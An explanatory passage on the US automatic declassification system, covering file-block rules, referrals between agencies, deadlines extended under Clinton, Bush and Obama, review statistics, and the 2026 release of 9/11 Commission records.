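An integral file block is a group of records that an agency keeps together as a unit, such as the papers on one topic or from one presidency. Since 2003, the newest record in a block has set the declassification date for the whole block. Reviewers can therefore review the block once instead of every year, but its older records are declassified later than they would be on their own.

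Suppose an office opened a file in 1970 and closed it in 1995. On its own, a page from 1970 would reach 25 years in 1995. If the whole file were one block, that page would stay classified until 31 December 2020, when it was 50 years old. Blocks this long have existed. David found a Defense Department collection on foreign military bases that ran from 1944 to 1991, and under the 2003 rule none of it was due to open before 2016.

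Obama's order now requires all records in a block to be dated within 10 years of the oldest, so the office would have to divide its file. The table compares the old treatment with one possible division.

| Block | Declassified at the end of | Age of the oldest page |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1995, as one block | 2020 | 50 years |
| 1970–1980 | 2005 | 35 years |
| 1981–1991 | 2016 | 35 years |
| 1992–1995 | 2020 | 28 years |

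The ten-year limit on the delay doesn't affect retention periods, which David says also run from the newest document in a collection. The State Department stored the Secret files of its Legal Adviser from 1922 to 1983 as one collection with a 30-year retention period. Most of them came up for declassification in 2006, but the department didn't have to send any to the Archives until 2014, when the oldest were 92 years old. David recommends splitting such collections so that the older papers can go to the Archives first.

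## Referrals between agencies

A classified document often contains information from more than one agency because officials quote each other's reports. Obama's order generally leaves the power to declassify a piece of information with the agency that classified it. The State Department may be willing to open an old cable but unable to because one paragraph came from the CIA. Officials call the CIA's claim on that paragraph an equity. The Public Interest Declassification Board defines an equity as information that another agency created or classified, or that merely concerns its activities, and that only that agency can declassify.

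Referrals make sense because a State Department reviewer can't know whether the source of a 1985 CIA report is still alive, but the CIA can check. However, each additional agency with information on a page also has to review it and can keep it closed.

### A cable with three owners

Suppose an American embassy sent a Secret cable to Washington in March 2001 about a border dispute. One paragraph summarises a CIA report and another quotes Defense Department troop numbers. The cable is due for automatic declassification on 31 December 2026.

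eCFR's *§ 2001.34 Referrals*, the online text of the binding regulation, sets out the procedure. The State Department, as the "primary reviewing agency", has to spot both paragraphs before that date. Its reviewer attaches a tab, Standard Form 715, and records the referral for a database at the National Declassification Center (NDC). The tab is only for information that could reasonably be expected to fall under one of the nine exemptions. Agencies also should not receive referrals for information they have no authority to exempt, according to The Black Vault's *ISOO Notice 2019-01*, a copy of the yearly list of eligible agencies. Fewer agencies hold exemptions at 50 years than at 25, so an older document should have fewer possible vetoes.

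If the reviewer overlooks the CIA paragraph, the cable can be declassified with that paragraph still in it. David reports that such oversights happened occasionally in the programme's early years. If the reviewer suspects that the cable contains nuclear data, the Energy Department must also review it. If the department finds any, the 25-year rule no longer applies to the cable.

Once the National Archives has taken in the cable, the NDC formally notifies the CIA and the Defense Department that they can review it. Defense reviewers can see the CIA's paragraph for this purpose without the CIA's consent. Each agency reviews its own information and sends its decision to the NDC, which records it. An agency that wants to withhold something on other grounds, such as personal privacy, must identify the information and the relevant law in its reply.

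If all three agencies reviewing a cable agree to release it, the cable is declassified and waits for archivists to process it. If the CIA exempts a single sentence, the whole cable stays closed under pass/fail review.

### How vetoes multiply

*Government Declassification Watchdog* (2015), a National Security Archive blog post, argues that historic documents do not need "fourteen sets of eyes". The Archive is a private research group that campaigns for open records. The table gives a hypothetical example of what repeated review could do if each agency cleared nine documents in ten, decided independently of the others and took a year.

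| Agencies with an equity | Documents that all of them clear | Wait if they review in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 year |
| 2 | 81% | 2 years |
| 3 | 73% | 3 years |
| 5 | 59% | 5 years |
| 14 | 23% | 14 years |

No agency in the table is especially secretive. But if each document needs approval from five of them, and they decide independently, each agency would have to clear about 98 percent of the documents for 90 percent to be released.

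The weakest assumption is that agencies decide independently, since a sensitive subject is likely to worry all of them. Suppose five agencies would all refuse the same 5 percent of documents, and each would independently refuse another 5 percent. Each agency still clears 90 percent, but together they clear about 72 percent. The combined figure would be 90 percent if the five always agreed, and 50 percent if no two ever objected to the same document. Agencies with equities in a document usually look at different passages, so their decisions are probably less alike than if they all reviewed the same one.

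The delays add up when agencies review a document one after another, but when they all review it at once, the wait is only as long as the slowest review. The regulation uses both methods for scanned papers from presidential libraries. The main owner gets up to a year to review a document and list the other agencies with an equity in it, and then those agencies all get the same period of up to a year for their own reviews. However many owners there are, the reviews should end within two years of the first notice, provided the NDC sends the later notices promptly.

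The National Security Archive blames repeated equity reviews and pass/fail review for the NDC's refusal to open 41 percent of the pages it had finished by December 2013. It also points out that nearly 92 percent of documents requested under mandatory review, where agencies have to redact, open at least in part. Agencies must refer those documents to other owners too, so the comparison, though rough, suggests that referrals mostly cause delay and that pass/fail review accounts for more of the refusals.

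### What happens when an agency does not answer

Under section 3.3(d)(3) of Obama's order, an agency has one year to give a final decision on a referral from the NDC, or three years if the referral comes from a central review facility that another agency runs. If it misses the deadline, its equities in the records "shall be automatically declassified". If an agency and the NDC disagree about the review period, the director of ISOO sets it.

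An agency that misses the deadline to answer a referral loses only its own right to object. If the Defense Department never answered about a 2001 cable but the CIA refused to declassify it, the cable would stay closed. A refusal counts as an answer, so an agency running out of time can protect its information by refusing quickly, if an exemption applies.

There is little sign that equities lapse this way. Nearly three years after Obama signed the order, the Public Interest Declassification Board described agencies reviewing documents one after another "with little pressure for timely action", in a chapter called *The Declassification System*. Agencies would probably have felt more pressure if they were regularly losing control of their information. David found that by the end of 2012 agencies had examined about 75 percent of 1.8 million pages selected from the libraries of Presidents Truman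 to Carter, but he doesn't report that the remaining 450,000 or so opened by default. Equities may have lapsed without outsiders noticing, since the evidence would be in the NDC's own records.

The rule's main weakness is that its time limit starts when the NDC makes the referral, not when the document turns 25. Before the declassification date, the State Department only has to identify the cable "for later referral", and the tab then keeps the cable closed past that date. The NDC decides when to send the referral, using a schedule of five fiscal years that it updates annually. George W. Bush's 2003 order gave shared records three extra years, but that period ended on a fixed date. David notes that Obama's order replaced it with a limit that runs from the actual referral.

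If the State Department keeps the 2001 cable for 30 years and the NDC schedules the referral four years after it arrives, the notice goes out in 2035. If an agency did not respond, its equity would lapse in 2036, when the cable is 35 years old. The wait may be even longer. The *Minutes* (2024) of the Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation, which advises the State Department, show officials still working that December on moving the department's central files for 1980, then 44 years old, to the National Archives. The discussion was about mismatched files and classification markings, so referrals were not the only obstacle.

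The NDC has a reason to spread referrals out. If it sent every shared page at once, all the deadlines would fall at the same time, and agencies might refuse whole collections to avoid missing them. At the end of 2012, the NDC still had about 265 million pages to finish at its main site. According to David, roughly half of them needed the nuclear check, work on other agencies' equities, or both. But the order sets no limit on how long a tabbed document can wait for its referral, so a shortage of reviewers postpones the deadline.

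### Attempts to reduce the number of reviews

In the memorandum that accompanied his order, Obama told agencies that "further referrals of these records are not required" for the backlog at the National Archives, except for records that would clearly reveal human sources or key weapon designs. The NDC carried on with multiple equity reviews, which the National Security Archive calls a refusal to follow the President's instruction. The quoted wording doesn't fully support that charge, because it permits the NDC to skip referrals without forbidding them, so an agency worried about its secrets could still ask to review the records.

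The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012) found that agencies rarely shared their declassification guidance because they feared losing control of their information. Without that guidance, a reviewer at another department has to guess what the CIA or the Navy still considers secret. Wrong guesses lead to unnecessary referrals and to missed ones, which put real secrets at risk. The board expected the problem to grow because newer records increasingly combine information from several agencies.

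The board recommended abolishing the extra three years for shared records so that agencies would have to review them together. Agencies that did not share their guidance would lose the right to review their equities in shared archival records. The board also wanted reviewers to concentrate on the most sensitive files and accept some risk with the rest. In its letter to Obama, it acknowledged that agencies had responded with "a number of negative comments" and that few officials saw a fundamental problem.

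The main proposals have not become rules. In August 2026 the regulation still allowed three years for referrals from agency facilities, and it contains no penalty for an agency that does not share its guidance. The National Security Archive reports that in December 2014 the board still criticised page-by-page review by "one, two or more persons" as unsustainable. The Archive would go further and let one trained reviewer decide for the whole government. It cites the board that reviewed the Kennedy assassination records as proof that this can work, although that board was backed by a law and covered a single subject.

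### The Foreign Relations series

The State Department has also long had trouble with other agencies' reviews. Since 1861 it has published *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a series of more than 550 volumes of documents on American diplomacy. A 1991 law requires the volumes to be thorough and accurate and to appear within 30 years of the events they cover, and it gives other agencies 120 days to complete a declassification review.

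The latest annual account is the State Department's *Report to Congress on The Foreign Relations of the United States*, which the Office of the Historian's *Reports to Congress* (2026) page dates to February 2026. It lists 46 volumes in declassification review, 25 of which have been there for five years or more. The department describes slow reviews between agencies as the largest obstacle to publishing on time, and says many take a decade or longer. Records evidently aren't released just because a review misses the 120-day limit.

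One finished volume covers North Africa from 1981 to 1988. The State Department, the CIA, the Defense Department and the National Security Council all reviewed it, and the State Department announced its publication in December 2024, six years after the 30-year mark. The reviewers did not cause all of that delay, since the historian who compiled the volume told the advisory committee that he began his research in 2015, three years before it was due. The series concentrates on major decisions, which tend to involve several agencies and sensitive papers, so an ordinary box of cables would probably clear faster.

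In 2025 the department began releasing single chapters as agencies cleared them, so that one disputed document no longer holds up a whole volume. It released the chapters on Canada, West Germany and the Nordic countries from a volume on Western Europe during the Carter administration, while six other chapters had not yet been cleared. The department also reports fewer redactions and appeals in Defense Department reviews, which it credits to its historians' detailed justifications for releasing more. Nuclear history is still slow to clear. According to the department, the Energy Department and parts of the Defense Department have declined to release old information about the military use of nuclear weapons even when it meets the government's criteria for declassification.

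Documents about covert actions have been even harder to declassify, because agencies won't review them until the government acknowledges that the operation took place. In 2015 the CIA agreed to acknowledge four covert actions in future volumes, FAS reported. When asked which ones, a CIA spokesman replied that such programmes are not officially declassified until the series covers them. In 2016 the process for acknowledging covert actions "effectively halted", in the State Department's words, which stalled volumes from several presidencies. The department gives no reason for the halt.

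The process stayed stuck until 2025, when the department tried a new procedure with the National Security Council's support. The council then acknowledged seven covert actions, though no deadline forced it to. It told agencies to start reviewing the documents, so the volumes still need clearance from every agency with an interest in them.

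## How the deadline kept moving

The first deadline under Clinton's order was 17 April 2000, and most agencies were not ready for it. Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each signed an order that gave agencies longer. Clinton signed his five months before the deadline then in force, in 1999, Bush 23 days before, in 2003, and Obama two days before, in 2009.

| Deadline | Set by | Records covered | Why the date changed | Pages outstanding |
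|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2000 | Clinton, Executive Order 12958 (April 1995) | All permanent records over 25 years old | Original date | Over 1.5 billion at the start |
| 17 October 2001 | Clinton, Executive Order 13142 (November 1999) | Those with one agency's information | Most agencies would miss April 2000 | Part of 1.3 billion |
| 17 April 2003 | Same order | Those with several agencies' information, or mostly about intelligence sources or methods | Same | Part of 1.3 billion |
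| 31 December 2006 | Bush, Executive Order 13292 (March 2003) | All permanent records over 25 years old | Unreviewed backlog | About 400 million |
| 31 December 2009 | Same order | Records referred to other agencies | Referrals were slow | 138 million (2005 estimate) |
| No fixed date | Obama, Executive Order 13526 (December 2009) | Records referred to other agencies | Agencies were not ready | Unknown |
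| 31 December 2013 | Obama, memorandum (December 2009) | Backlog at the National Archives | New promise | Over 400 million |

David's figure of 1.3 billion pages covers everything outside the exempt file series in 1999, including pages that agencies had already reviewed. The 400 million pages in the 2003 backlog were ones that agencies had yet to review, while the 400 million in the 2009 backlog were already at the National Archives, held up by unfinished referrals and doubts about the quality of earlier reviews.

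### From April 2000 to December 2006

The White House's *Amendment to Executive Order 12958* (1999), Clinton's second order, extends the deadline from five years to six and a half, and to eight for shared and intelligence records. It gives no reason. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Declassification deadline extended by presidential order* (1999) that the general policy had not changed.

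Executive Order 13142 gave agencies more time to read their records and a second chance to propose exemptions if they had missed the original date. According to ISOO's *Impact of Executive Order 13142* (1999), that date had been October 1999, and the new order let agencies propose exemptions until 180 days before each new deadline. However, ISOO had to approve each agency's list of records that qualified for the later date. The year-end date in today's rule also comes from this order, and Bush's order kept it.

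The 25-year cutoff kept advancing while agencies worked on the backlog. The April 2000 deadline covered records up to April 1975, but by the end of 2006 the rule had reached those of 1981. Agencies would have had to deal with these newer records anyway, but postponement added nearly seven more years of them to a single deadline.

Bush signed his order on 25 March 2003. According to ISOO's *Revisions to Executive Order 12958 on Classified National Security Information*, its main purpose was to give agencies another three and a half years for the unreviewed backlog. The extension was about that long for records with more than one agency's information, which were due that April. But records with only one agency's information had been due in October 2001, so Bush extended their deadline by more than five years, 17 months after it had passed.

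Under the wording of Clinton's 1999 order, any of those single-agency pages that nobody had exempted should have been declassified by October 2001. But ISOO wrote in 2003 as though automatic declassification had not yet begun, and called the older wording unclear about which documents were covered. Agencies seem to have kept treating the pages as classified, in which case the deadline had no effect.

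### Four new grounds for delay

Bush's order, *Further Amendment to Executive Order 12958, as Amended, Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2003), kept the nine exemptions and added four grounds on which a record could open later than the general date. The first, the file-block rule, dates a whole block of records by its newest one. An agency could also delay opening microfilm, motion pictures, tapes and similar media for up to five years, because they are harder to review. It could take up to three more years to open records that another agency had sent it shortly before the deadline. If it discovered records that it had accidentally failed to review, it could keep them closed for up to three years after the discovery.

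The file-block delay applied automatically. For the other three delays, an agency only had to notify ISOO's director, whereas the interagency panel could reject an ordinary exemption. Obama's order later required consultation for special media and overlooked records, but agencies still did not need approval.

The ground for delaying overlooked records is odd, because the 1995 rule was supposed to open exactly those records that nobody had reviewed. It also has no cutoff date, so an agency that found a box of 1975 papers in 2015 could have kept them closed until 2018. The clause softened Garfinkel's principle that an agency which did nothing would lose its secrets. It is still defensible, since a forgotten box may contain an agent's name as easily as any other.

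David shows how the delays add up, using a 1962 roll of Army microfilm that also contains State Department information. The government usually counts one roll as 2,600 pages. This roll turned 25 in 1987, so Clinton's original order would have declassified it by April 2000. Bush's order moved the date to the end of 2006. The extra five years allowed for film moved it to the end of 2011, and the extra three years allowed for a second department's information moved it to the end of 2014, when the roll would be 52 years old.

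If the roll had belonged to a file block whose newest film dated from 1985, the count would have started from the end of 2010 and ended in 2018 instead of 2014. Obama's order removed the fixed deadline for shared records five years before the 2014 date, so the State Department's part of the roll no longer had a set date.

ISOO's *Report to the President* (2005) estimated that agencies still had 155 million pages of text to deal with by the end of 2006. By its estimates, the later deadlines covered about twice as many pages, with 138 million pages of referrals due in 2009 and 174 million pages of special media due in 2011. The estimate for special media had doubled in a year, after ISOO asked agencies that wanted the extra five years to say how much they had.

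Over the year, 105 million pages came off the main backlog of 260 million, but agencies had reviewed only 44 million of them. The other 61 million were removed through recounting. Some of the recounting properly removed temporary records and personnel folders wrongly marked as classified. In other cases, agencies applied the file-block rule or moved film and tape into the category with a later deadline. ISOO did not report how many pages each change accounted for.

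ISOO expected agencies to have declassified, exempted, referred or delayed about 98 percent of the covered records by the end of 2006, so an agency could meet the deadline without declassifying any of them.

### The deadline for referrals

In the same report, ISOO warned that many agencies might miss the 2009 date for referrals unless they changed how they worked. It suggested releasing low-risk series in bulk and sharing declassification guides, so that one agency could apply another's exemptions without sending the document over.

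Obama signed his order on 29 December 2009. Unredacted (2009), the National Security Archive's blog, explained that he had to act before the end of the year because some agencies considered large groups of records not ready for release. The problem had developed under earlier Presidents, but his administration did not want to appear to limit openness without offering something in return. His order dropped the fixed date and relied instead on the time limits for individual referrals.

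Obama's *Memorandum on Implementation of the Executive Order, "Classified National Security Information"* (2009) set an end-of-2013 target for the National Archives backlog. According to *Unredacted*, meeting it would require output to rise from 44 million pages a year to 100 million. By the end of 2012, the National Declassification Center had finished about 94 million pages in three years and expected to miss the target.

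This deadline was weaker than the ones before it because it set no automatic outcome if the Archives missed it. The pages would stay in the vault, and the agencies whose information was holding them up would lose nothing.

Public comments gathered for Obama's review show that opinion had soured by then. According to one comment in *Summary of Comments Received from the Public*, automatic declassification was "neither automatic" nor effective at opening the large body of exempt records. Another commenter called it "a commitment to the American people".

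### Why the dates moved

At each deadline, agencies still had an enormous number of unread pages, largely because many agencies had started late and then read everything instead of releasing low-level material in bulk. Each President therefore had to choose between letting the pages be declassified unread and extending the deadline.

Extending the deadline was easier than meeting it. If one of the released pages had named a living agent, newspapers would have reported it and the President would have taken the blame. The delay hurt historians, who mostly could not know what they were missing. Because the deadline was in an executive order, moving it took only the President's signature.

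Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if its maker will prefer to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Clinton needed a strict date in 1995 so that agencies would hire reviewers. By late 1999 the date had prompted all the hiring it was going to, and enforcing it would only have declassified pages nobody had reviewed. An agency that foresaw this had less reason to hurry, which left more pages unreviewed and made an extension more likely.

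A deadline can still work when people doubt it will hold. Suppose that reviewing a collection costs an agency $1 million, and that its officials would pay $5 million to keep it from being released unreviewed. Finishing the review on time is worthwhile if they think the deadline has more than a one in five chance of holding. This fits how some agencies started early, when nobody had guaranteed them an extension. Each postponement presumably made officials less confident in the next deadline, but for sensitive files their confidence could fall a long way before it made sense to stop reviewing.

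Time inconsistency explains some of the changes better than others. The Kyl-Lott amendment added its nuclear search only 18 months before the original deadline, so Clinton could reasonably have argued that the 1995 timetable no longer suited the work. The September 2001 attacks also gave agencies new priorities, although ISOO linked the attacks to other parts of Bush's order and not to the extension.

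The 2009 deadline is the clearest case. When Bush set it in 2003, the law already required the nuclear search, and agencies were known to work slowly. ISOO foresaw the problem in 2005 and recommended remedies. The agencies still were not ready in 2009, and Obama dropped the deadline.

### The argument that the deadline worked

ISOO took a much more favourable view. It held that the deadline was meant to force agencies to do reviews they were already required to do, and that it had been "very successful" because agencies had declassified about a billion pages by 2003. ISOO said Bush's order "virtually institutionalizes" automatic declassification, since it kept the rule and changed only the timetable. The Federation of American Scientists reported that William Leonard, ISOO's director, later wrote that conceiving the idea was one thing and implementing it "quite another".

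Bush deserves some credit for keeping the rule, since he could have gone back to open-ended secrecy, as Reagan had in 1982. But the order that kept it also let agencies reclassify documents they had already released and let the Director of Central Intelligence veto the panel's decisions to release intelligence information. The Federation of American Scientists (2006), usually a critic of government secrecy, called the rule "a genuine innovation" and credited Clinton for adopting it and Bush for not abandoning it.

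The pace of review also suggests that officials were responding to the deadline. By autumn 2003 agencies had reviewed about 1.37 billion pages, or more than 150 million a year. In the next fiscal year, the first full one after Bush's extension, they reviewed 44 million. They then planned to speed up to about 78 million a year in the last 15 months before the new deadline. This is weak evidence, because agencies had probably left the hardest files until last and the faster rate was only planned.

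The deadline took effect on 31 December 2006, more than six and a half years late. The only records that David could confirm as automatically declassified that day were 270 million pages at the FBI, which had just given up its blanket exemption. The bureau did not disclose what they were, and someone still had to check them for private information before the public could see them. Most of these pages were also missing from ISOO's forecast, which had put the remaining work for the whole government at only 155 million pages. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, was one of seven agencies that had not given ISOO enough information to assess.

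Every agency except the FBI appears to have finished reviewing by the deadline, so the threat of automatic declassification had worked on them, though slowly. But Bush's order had already postponed the deadline for referrals and film, which were among the hardest records to review. When the deadline took effect, these agencies had few records left that it could open.

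## What the rule has released and what it withholds today

By ISOO's count, agencies declassified about 1.3 billion pages from 1995 through 2011. ISOO gave no figure for how many pages the rule covered in that period, so David estimated about 2.5 billion. If both numbers are right, agencies had declassified a little over half of the old permanent records. They had exempted the rest, were still reviewing them, or were waiting for another agency to do so.

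The pace fell sharply after the first few years. Agencies had declassified about a billion pages by early 2003, or roughly 125 million a year, but the other 300 million took until the end of 2011, at about 35 million a year. The later rate was still five times the rate under Reagan's order. But David's estimate for 2011 is about 300 million pages higher than ISOO's for 2005. On these rough numbers, around 50 million pages a year were reaching the age limit, faster than agencies were clearing them.

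David doubts the figure of 1.3 billion declassified pages, for reasons that mostly suggest it is too high. Some agencies probably counted unclassified pages filed with classified ones. If three agencies each cleared their own part of one document, all three may have reported it. Some "declassified" pages may still have needed the nuclear check or a search for private information before the public could see them.

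ISOO's total may leave out the FBI's 270 million pages, which lost their classification without review at the end of 2006. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, reported only 20 million pages declassified over the whole period, and David's sources don't show whether ISOO added the FBI's pages separately.

The table gives his figures for individual agencies. The figures stop at 2006 for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites.

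| Agency | Pages reviewed | Pages declassified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 102 million | 86 million | 84% |
| National Security Agency | 48 million | 38 million | 79% |
| NASA | 8.2 million | 5.5 million | 67% |
| Army | 295 million | 188 million | 64% |
| Navy | 592 million | 371 million | 63% |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 111 million | 60 million | 54% |
| Air Force | 108 million | 44 million | 41% |
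| Joint Chiefs of Staff | 15 million | 5.5 million | 37% |
| CIA | 170 million | 37 million | 22% |
| Justice Department | 100 million | 20 million | 20% |
| Agency for International Development | 7.2 million | 1 million | 14% |
| Energy Department | 15 million | 1 million | 7% |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 1.5 million | 71,000 | 5% |

The CIA's share is low even though the agency doesn't use pass/fail review. Its files presumably contain more about sources and methods than the State Department's. The Energy Department's 7 percent is also unsurprising, since many of its old records contain nuclear data.

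More oddly, the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, declassified nearly four in five of the pages it reviewed. But a file series exemption let it leave whole series unreviewed, and the table counts only reviewed pages. A high share can mean that an agency is generous, or that it kept its most sensitive files out of the count. The foreign aid agency's 14 percent is harder to explain by the secrecy of its work. Perhaps its files contain many reports from other agencies, which it can't declassify on its own.

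### How much of it anyone can read

ISOO reported that 460 million of the pages declassified from 1995 to 2006 were open to the public by 2006, less than half of the total declassified. David thinks even that figure is too high, and he adds that only a small quantity reached the National Archives' shelves in the following years.

Most of the records that became available to the public were created by lower-level offices between the Second World War and the 1960s. Page totals don't show this because they count a box of routine supply orders the same as a box of the Defense Secretary's memos.

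The National Declassification Center recounted the backlog in the Archives' vaults, previously put at 400 million pages, and got 361 million. It then asked the public which records to process first and sorted them into four groups. About 90 percent fell into the group for records of high interest that were difficult to process, including large collections from the State Department, the FBI, the Joint Chiefs and the armed services.

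By the end of 2012 the centre had established what earlier reviewers had done with all 361 million pages and what step came next. It had finished processing nearly 94 million pages and released 57 million of them, or 61 percent. Most were lower-level papers, and some dated back to the Second World War. Very few high-level files had been completed, and those of the Defense Secretaries and their deputies from the late 1950s to the early 1970s were still waiting. If the centre began with the easier boxes, a smaller share of the remaining 265 million pages was probably released. The centre had also reviewed more than 1,300 films by mid-2012 and declassified almost 700.

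Obama's 2013 target covered only the pages that were in the vaults in 2009. Agencies have sent millions more since then, and these had no processing deadline, whatever their age. The centre could therefore finish the 361 million pages and still have a large backlog.

The presidential libraries have fewer records but also fewer staff. The Reagan Library held about 8 million classified pages in 2013, nearly all more than 25 years old. In 2007, its archivists told the Public Interest Declassification Board that they would need a hundred years to process all the library's records, classified and unclassified, with the staff they had.

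### Records that agencies took back

Agencies have also closed records that were already open. In late 2005 the historian Matthew Aid noticed that documents he had copied at the National Archives were no longer on the shelves. Reviewers from the CIA, the Air Force and other agencies had been removing papers from open boxes, and the Archives had agreed to keep quiet about it.

After auditing the withdrawals, ISOO reported in April 2006 that ten separate efforts had removed at least 25,315 records since 1995. Its auditors examined 1,353 of these and judged that 64 percent clearly still met the standard for classification, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were doubtful.

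This audit gives agencies some support for their caution. If the sample was typical, about 16,000 records that should have stayed classified had been on open shelves. But agencies had also wrongly removed about 6,000. Since nobody announced the withdrawals, a researcher could not tell whether an agency had taken back a missing document or an archivist had misfiled it. Withdrawing a paper also does nothing about the copies that people like Aid already have at home.

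Obama's order made reclassification harder. An agency head must now decide personally and in writing, document by document, that it is needed to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage" to national security. If the public could already read the document at the National Archives, the Archivist closes access to it while ISOO's director decides whether to approve the reclassification. But these limits protect only documents that were released "under proper authority". An agency whose information another agency released by mistake can argue that the document was never properly declassified.

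### Reviewers and their workload

The rule's output has become harder to follow. The data chapter of the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers the cost of security clearances, the number of officials who may classify information, and staffing. It doesn't give the number of pages that agencies reviewed or declassified, so nobody can use it to update the 1.3 billion figure.

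Agencies told ISOO that they had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working mainly on declassification. Of these, 539 handled requests under the Freedom of Information Act, 390 worked on automatic declassification, 97 handled mandatory reviews, and 45 did systematic review, in which an agency works through its old records whether or not a deadline applies. More staff time therefore goes to documents that somebody has requested than to documents coming due for automatic declassification. Agencies also reported 649 full-time posts for inspecting their own classification programmes.

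If each of the 390 reviewers read 1,000 pages a day for 220 days a year, together they would read about 86 million pages. About 50 million pages reached the age limit each year between 2005 and 2011, so they could keep up if each page needed one reader. If a second agency had to read half of the pages, the same 390 people would finish about 57 million, which is still enough. If every page needed a second reading, they would finish only 43 million and fall behind. Real reviewers may be faster or slower than this, and the yearly intake may have changed since 2011.

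An Air Force notice from August 2026 put the Pentagon's hard-copy backlog at about 140 million pages, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* (2026). It isn't clear how much of that falls under the 25-year rule.

The staffing numbers, like the page counts, come from the agencies, and ISOO has reason to be wary of what agencies report. They reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether the drop after 2021 reflected real cuts or different accounting.

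Errors in the documents that agencies write today will slow later reviews. ISOO's inspectors found errors in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents they checked in fiscal 2024. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. A reviewer who opens such a document in 2049 won't know which agencies supplied the information and will have to guess where to refer it. Some documents had the wrong duration of classification. ISOO also checked nine classification guides and found eight deficient, including one that did not properly specify declassification dates or events.

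The volume of classified records is also growing. The Public Interest Declassification Board wrote in 2012 that agencies were creating petabytes of classified data every year, which would quickly exceed everything they had declassified since 1995. Email was common in government by 2001, so the records now coming due include far more of it than those that came due a decade ago.

Officials have for years discussed changing the rules. The National Security Council began reviewing the classification system in June 2022, but according to ISOO the review had produced no new policies by the end of 2024. In August 2025 ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, told President Trump that the system had "operated largely unchanged for over seventy years". A year later ISOO was still issuing notices under Obama's order.

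In a memo of 5 October 2026, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, gave the Air Force 180 days to introduce a limited version of an AI-aided tool called the Automated Classification Management Environment. If the pilot works, the tool will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. That would help people mark new documents consistently, which might spare future reviewers some of the errors ISOO found. For old paper records, the memo only asks officials to work on technical solutions. The Public Interest Declassification Board discussed the tool at its November meeting, according to *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026), a post on the board's blog.

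Software could make the first reading of a page much cheaper. But it would not remove the obstacles of referrals and pass/fail review.

### The September 11 records

Records from 2001 reach their automatic declassification date on 31 December 2026. They include records of what agencies knew before the September 11 attacks and how they responded in the first months afterwards. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) calls this date their "automatic declassification review deadline", and agencies have treated it as a review deadline since the 1990s.

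The board most wanted the records of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, which finished its work in 2004. The commission had asked that its papers be opened as fully as possible in January 2009, but many stayed classified long afterward. Under the 25-year rule, the last of them would not be due for automatic declassification until the end of 2029.

The board concentrated on two sets of records. The first was the commission's 7,000-word summary of the President's Daily Briefs, the intelligence reports prepared each day for the President. The summary drew on every brief from the three years before the attacks that mentioned al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden, Afghanistan or closely related subjects. The second set consisted of seventeen interviews with the President, the Vice President, senior officials and experts.

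The board could have asked for the briefs themselves, but several agencies would then have had to review many very sensitive records. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026) explains that the summary would also help researchers identify other documents to request.

The board held a public meeting on the records in May 2021 and wrote to President Biden that year. In 2022 it appealed to the interagency panel for the summary, and that November a redacted record of the commission's interview with George W. Bush and Dick Cheney came out. More meetings followed in January 2023 and January 2026, the latter at the Capitol. On 30 June 2026 the board wrote to President Trump, and the National Security Council then directed the panel to review the records.

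The summary came out on 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, along with the commission's interviews with Condoleezza Rice, Samuel Berger, Richard Clarke, George Tenet and Michael Scheuer. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) also describes interviews with Bill Clinton and Al Gore, but does not list them among those released that day. The CIA released 71 items from the daily briefs that day, which it called its largest single release of such material about the attacks.

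Neither date led to the release of these papers. The commission's date had passed more than 17 years earlier, and the automatic date was still at least a year away. The board's appeal for the summary had been open for about four years, but the release came ten weeks after the board's letter to Trump. Some of the review may have been done before the letter, so the work probably took longer than ten weeks. Still, the long wait seems to have been due more to low priority than to difficulty. By the time of the release, the anniversary was approaching, members of Congress were asking, and the White House wanted the records out, as it had with the Kennedy assassination files.

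Agencies reviewed these records line by line, which they could do quickly because there were so few. They couldn't review hundreds of millions of pages that way, and most old records have no anniversary or pressure from a senator to speed up their release.

Families of the victims are still asking for other records, which they believe link the Saudi government to the hijackers. Saudi Arabia denies any role. In 2004 the commission found no evidence that the Saudi government as an institution had funded al-Qaeda. The families' lawsuit has already made some evidence public, including a video of the U.S. Capitol filmed by Omar al-Bayoumi, a Saudi man who helped two of the hijackers find housing in San Diego. CBS News' *Blanche vows to release more 9/11 documents* (2026) reports that the September releases were not the records the families want.

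Attorney General Todd Blanche told CBS that more records would come out but gave no timeline. He said the government was withholding documents only to protect properly classified information, not to shield any country. Nobody outside the government can check this without seeing the documents. The White House has said its staff are looking for records that match the families' request.

A federal appeals court in New York heard arguments in the 9/11 families' lawsuit against Saudi Arabia on 7 October 2026. According to Mint's *9/11 families vs Saudi Arabia* (2026), the argument was about whether Saudi Arabia could remain a defendant, and the judges did not rule that day. The Pulse of NH's *9/11 families to seek release of documents* (2026) had reported that the families would ask the court to order the government to release the documents, but a decision on whether Saudi Arabia remains a defendant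 would not in itself release any American files.

Some of the papers the families want may date from 2001 and so come due this December, but that may not help them much. A report about a foreign government's possible part in the attacks could be exempt to protect intelligence sources or foreign relations, and a page containing CIA information can wait for a referral. The file-block rule could delay release further. If the FBI opened an investigative file in September 2001, added to it until 2011 and treats it as one block, the pages from 2001 won't come due until the end of 2036.

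## The Kennedy assassination records and a deadline set by statute

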